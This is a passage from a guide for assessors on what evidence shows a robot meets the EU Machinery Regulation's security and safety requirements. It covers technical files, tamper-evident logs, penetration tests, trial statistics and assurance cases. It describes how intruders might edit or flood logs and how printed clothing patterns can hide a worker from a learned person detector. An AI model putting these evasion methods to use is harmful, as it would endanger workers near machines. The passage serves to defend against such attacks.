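| (n) | For machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, a description of the system, its limitations, data, development and testing | Known weaknesses of a learned detector |
| (o) | Research and tests on safe assembly and putting into service | Security settings to check during installation |

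Annex IV does not mention threat assessments, but they belong under its point (b) because a risk assessment has to cover the risks in point (a) of section 1.2.1.

Sales brochures are not part of the technical file. Sheet 00.503 of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery states this in connection with emissions data, but the same reasoning applies to a brochure that calls a robot "cyber-secure". An assessor should look for evidence of that claim in the test results.

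The manufacturer must keep the file available for at least ten years after placing the machine on the market. A robot sold in January 2028 may still be working in 2045, seven years after the manufacturer is free to destroy the file. The file would also help an attacker, since it describes the machine's connections and remaining weaknesses. The Regulation requires the authorities and other parties to respect trade secrets, but the manufacturer still has to protect its own copy.

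#### When an authority can demand source code

A national authority can demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it gives reasons and needs the code to check compliance. If a robot moved with its gate open, for example, the authority could ask for the program that reads the gate switch. A request for the program that chooses where the next sack goes would be harder to justify.

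A machine's manufacturer may not have all the code. For example, a robot builder writes the logic that runs on a safety controller, but the controller's maker owns the built-in software. A safety controller sold separately has its own technical file, so the authority can send a second request to its maker.

Source code is less useful as evidence for a learned component. The Regulation defines it as the currently installed software in a form that is "understandable to humans". A detector's weights are millions of numbers that nobody can read as logic, and the program that multiplies them would explain very little. An assessor will learn more from the description of data, testing and limitations under point (n), although the manufacturer has to provide it only "where appropriate".

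It is less clear whether a notified body can demand source code. An application for type-examination includes the whole file, but point (m) refers only to requests from national authorities. For unit verification, the minimum list stops at point (g) and leaves out the code and the description of sensor-based systems. The notified body can still refuse a certificate if it cannot verify compliance, so a manufacturer may gain little by withholding the information.

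### The records a machine must keep

| Record | What it covers | How long | Who can ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Software the machine needs to operate safely | At all times | Not specified, but it must be easily accessible |
| Interventions in hardware | Legitimate and illegitimate interventions in hardware that gives access to critical software | Not specified | Not specified |
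| Interventions in software | Legitimate and illegitimate interventions, and changes to software or configuration | Not specified | Not specified |
| Tracing log | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Five years after the upload | A national authority, with reasons |
| Decision record | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection | A national authority, with reasons |

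The first three duties come from section 1.1.9 and the last two from section 1.2.1.

A version number on a screen is weak evidence of what software is running, because an intruder who replaces the safety program can copy the old number. A fingerprint of the program, calculated by hardware the intruder cannot alter, is stronger evidence, and an inspector can compare it with the fingerprint in the technical file.

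The machine's log also cannot show whether an intervention was legitimate. It can show that someone used a certain login at 02:14 and raised the speed limit from 250 to 2,000 millimetres per second. An investigator has to compare this with the maintenance schedule, and if no one had work planned that night, the login was probably stolen.

The five-year period starts when someone uploads safety software, which leaves a gap because an intruder may change a setting without uploading anything. A manufacturer can close this gap by keeping every log entry for five years from the day the machine recorded it. Even 20 entries a day of 200 bytes each would take up only about 7 megabytes over that time.

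The authority may also find it hard to get the log, because the Regulation's duties fall mainly on the manufacturer and the log is usually inside the customer's machine. The sales contract should therefore require the customer to preserve the log and let the manufacturer copy it.

#### Format, storage and protection

The Regulation does not prescribe a log format. CENELEC's December draft of EN 50742 has separate clauses on the types of intervention, the evidence to collect, logging, storage time and the protection of stored records. Its examples of log formats are in an informative annex, so they are not mandatory. The chapter of the Commission's guide released in November 2026 also covers the five-year log, according to IBF Solutions, but it is provisional and does not bind manufacturers or courts.

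Whatever format the records take, an investigator needs at least the time, the account or device, the old and new values, and the fingerprint of any new program. The machine's clock must also be right, since a two-hour error could lead the investigator to the wrong shift.

An intruder who has taken over the controller may try to edit its log. To make such edits detectable, the machine can store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. An intruder could still recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the machine should regularly send the latest one to a separate device. The log also has to survive repairs, which the logs at the Polish heating plant did not.

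An attacker can also fill the log with useless entries. If the log holds 100,000 entries and overwrites the oldest first, ten failed logins a second will erase every earlier entry in less than three hours. Storing records of changes to safety settings in a separate part of the memory keeps failed logins from overwriting them.

#### What a detector's record should contain

The one-year record is harder to design. A camera that takes 30 images a second, each 640 by 640 pixels, produces about 1.2 petabytes of uncompressed data a year. If the machine stores only the detector's output, at 100 bytes per image, the total falls to about 95 gigabytes.

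However, the output alone would not help to investigate an accident in which a patterned jacket caused the detector to miss its wearer, because the record would contain only an empty list of people. As a compromise, the machine could overwrite its images every few minutes but save them permanently whenever a laser scanner or bumper detects someone the camera missed. The saved images would also give the manufacturer early warning of a weak detector.

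If "self-evolving" excludes detectors that stop learning before they are sold, the one-year duty does not apply to them. A manufacturer would be wise to keep the record anyway, because it may be the only way to show that a detector worked properly.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What to ask for | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | The manufacturer considered the foreseeable ways to attack the machine | A list of all connections, and reasons for each rating | That the list is complete or the ratings are right |
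| Design review | No route leads from the network to the safety settings | Wiring and network diagrams, and the reviewer's objections | That the finished machine matches the drawings |
| Penetration test | Testers with stated skills, access and time did not cause a dangerous movement | The software version, the limits on the testers and all findings | That a better or more patient attacker would fail |
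| Update procedure | The machine accepts only software from its manufacturer | Tests with forged and outdated versions, and rules for handling the signing key | That the signed software is free of mistakes |
| Component certificates | A component has certain security features | The certified version and the conditions of use | That the features are switched on, or that nobody can bypass the component |

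An assessor can test a threat assessment by checking it for omissions, using the list of threats and mitigations in an annex to CENELEC's draft. If the machine has a USB socket that the assessment doesn't mention, the other conclusions deserve a closer look.

For electrical components, sheet 00.230 of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises notified bodies to consider how the component is actually used and check whether its certificate covers the specific requirements of the machinery law. The same approach suits security certificates.

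#### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the machine with the owner's permission. The result depends heavily on the rules. Two testers given ten days have 20 working days in total, whereas the hackers accused of the Triton attack allegedly spent months on the refinery. Testers who are not allowed to touch the safety controller, in case they damage it, cannot find out whether it would resist an attack.

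The most useful test of a machine gives the testers full control of its ordinary program. They then try to make the machine do something its safety functions should prevent, such as moving a robot arm with the gate open or faster than its limit. If they fail, the assessor has evidence that the safety functions hold even after a break-in. A test that ends at the login screen doesn't provide this evidence.

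Two teams that search for flaws independently can also give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 flaws are found by both. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so about 6 are left. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones.

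A test applies to one version of the software in one configuration. The test report should therefore include the program's fingerprint, and the manufacturer should explain which later changes would require a new test.

### What a test report on a learned component should state

The report should first identify what the testers examined, including the model, camera, lens and confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a detector find more people but also raise more false alarms, so results at one threshold are weak evidence of how it performs at another.

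The evidence should include how much the testers knew about the model. They may have had the model itself, a similar model, or only the finished machine. An assessor should expect at least one test with full knowledge of the model and, if the detector has a defence such as a filter, an adaptive attack on that defence.

The physical test conditions should match the workplace, including distance, angle, light, walking speed, and the size and material of the pattern. Tests on a screen or on edited image files are not enough.

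The test report should also count how often the arm failed to slow down or stop before an approaching person came within reach. Average precision, the usual score in research, does not measure this. A detector that misses someone in one image may still be safe if it finds them in the next, but it may not be if it loses them for a whole second.

Finally, the report should give the worst result and the number of trials for every combination of conditions. If testers try 100 patterns and only one hides the wearer, but does so every time, the average failure rate is 1%, even though an attacker will use the pattern that works.

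### What a number of successful trials can support

Suppose a detector misses an approaching person with probability p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no miss in n trials is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the miss rate were 1% or more, the chance of 299 trials without a miss would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no miss in 299 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, the same claim would require 473 trials.

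For other rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives a good estimate of the number of trials needed. The rule also shows how little a small test proves. Yan and colleagues tested their printed patches 20 times at each distance and angle. A detector that found the person in all 20 runs could still have a miss rate of up to 14% under those conditions.

Trials also have to be independent. Ten seconds of video contain 300 images, but they show the same person in the same light, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. If ten volunteers each walk up to the robot 30 times and the detector's success depends mainly on the person, the sample size is closer to 10 than to 300. Ten trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

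#### Comparing a detector with an interlock

A 1% miss rate is far too high for a safety function. If people pass the robot 200 times in a shift, the detector would miss two of those passes on average.

An interlock at performance level d has at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). For r = 10⁻⁶ per hour, this chance falls to 5% at about 3 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the interlock meets this limit would therefore take one robot running day and night for 342 years without a dangerous failure, or 100 robots for about three and a half years. The test would have to start again for every retrained version, unless the manufacturer could show that the old results still apply.

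Manufacturers avoid such tests for interlocks by calculating the failure rate from data on switches and contactors, which a laboratory can operate millions of times in a few weeks. They can't do this for a learned detector, because it has no parts with known failure rates to combine.

#### Why the figures do not apply to an attacker

Both calculations assume that the test conditions resemble those in use, but an attacker can choose conditions that the test is unlikely to include. Suppose one clothing pattern in 100,000 hides its wearer from the detector. A test with 299 randomly dressed people has only about a 0.3% chance of including that pattern, so it almost certainly won't reveal the problem. But if a worker finds the pattern and wears it every day, the detector will miss that worker every time, even though its miss rate for randomly dressed people is still below 1%.

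The 3 million hours have the same weakness. If nobody attacked the robots during that time, the hours provide no evidence about attacks. Attacks also don't occur at a constant rate, and their number can jump from zero to thousands on the day somebody publishes a method.

Statistical testing can still accurately measure how often one known attack succeeds. Testing one printed pattern at three distances and three angles, with 299 runs for each combination, takes 2,691 runs, or about 90 hours at two minutes per run. If the detector never misses, the assessor can be fairly sure that this pattern works less than 1% of the time in each of those conditions, but a slightly different pattern may still work.

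A successful attack proves that the weakness exists. When an attack fails, the assessor should ask how much effort and knowledge went into it rather than ask for the confidence level stated in the report.

### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Its writer divides a broad claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists what would prove it wrong. The Machinery Regulation does not require an assurance case, but recital 48 allows alternatives to harmonised standards if the technical file demonstrates compliance, and an assurance case is a clear way to demonstrate it.

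The palletising robot has a camera that slows the arm and a laser scanner that stops it. The manufacturer claims that the arm will not strike anyone who walks up to it, even if an attacker deceives the camera and controls the ordinary program.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner stops the arm when someone crosses the line | The scanner's certificate, and trials on the finished robot | A person crawling beneath the beam |
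| The arm stops before a walking person can reach it | Stopping time measured at full speed with the heaviest sack | Worn brakes |
| Neither the camera nor the ordinary program can weaken the scanner | Wiring diagrams, and a penetration test in which the testers controlled both | A setting that lets either of them choose a smaller protective zone |
| Nobody can change the scanner's settings unnoticed | A key switch, and a log protected against editing | A key left turned and a log nobody reads |

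The right-hand column lists what the assessor can check. If the arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.5, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 96 centimetres instead of 80, so the line is 16 centimetres too close. The manufacturer can design the machine to time each stop and block a restart when the brakes become too slow.

None of the four claims depends on the camera, so the assessor does not need to know whether a patterned jacket can fool it. If the manufacturer removed the scanner, it would also have to claim that the detector finds everyone, whatever they wear. The manufacturer has no evidence for that, and an assessor reading the case would see the gap even if the file contained hundreds of pages of test results.

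An assurance case does not make weak evidence stronger, and its author usually wants the machine to pass. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. A machine builder could similarly assume that its products are secure because it knows of no attacks on them. The assessor should therefore ask someone who did not write the case to try to prove at least one of its claims wrong.
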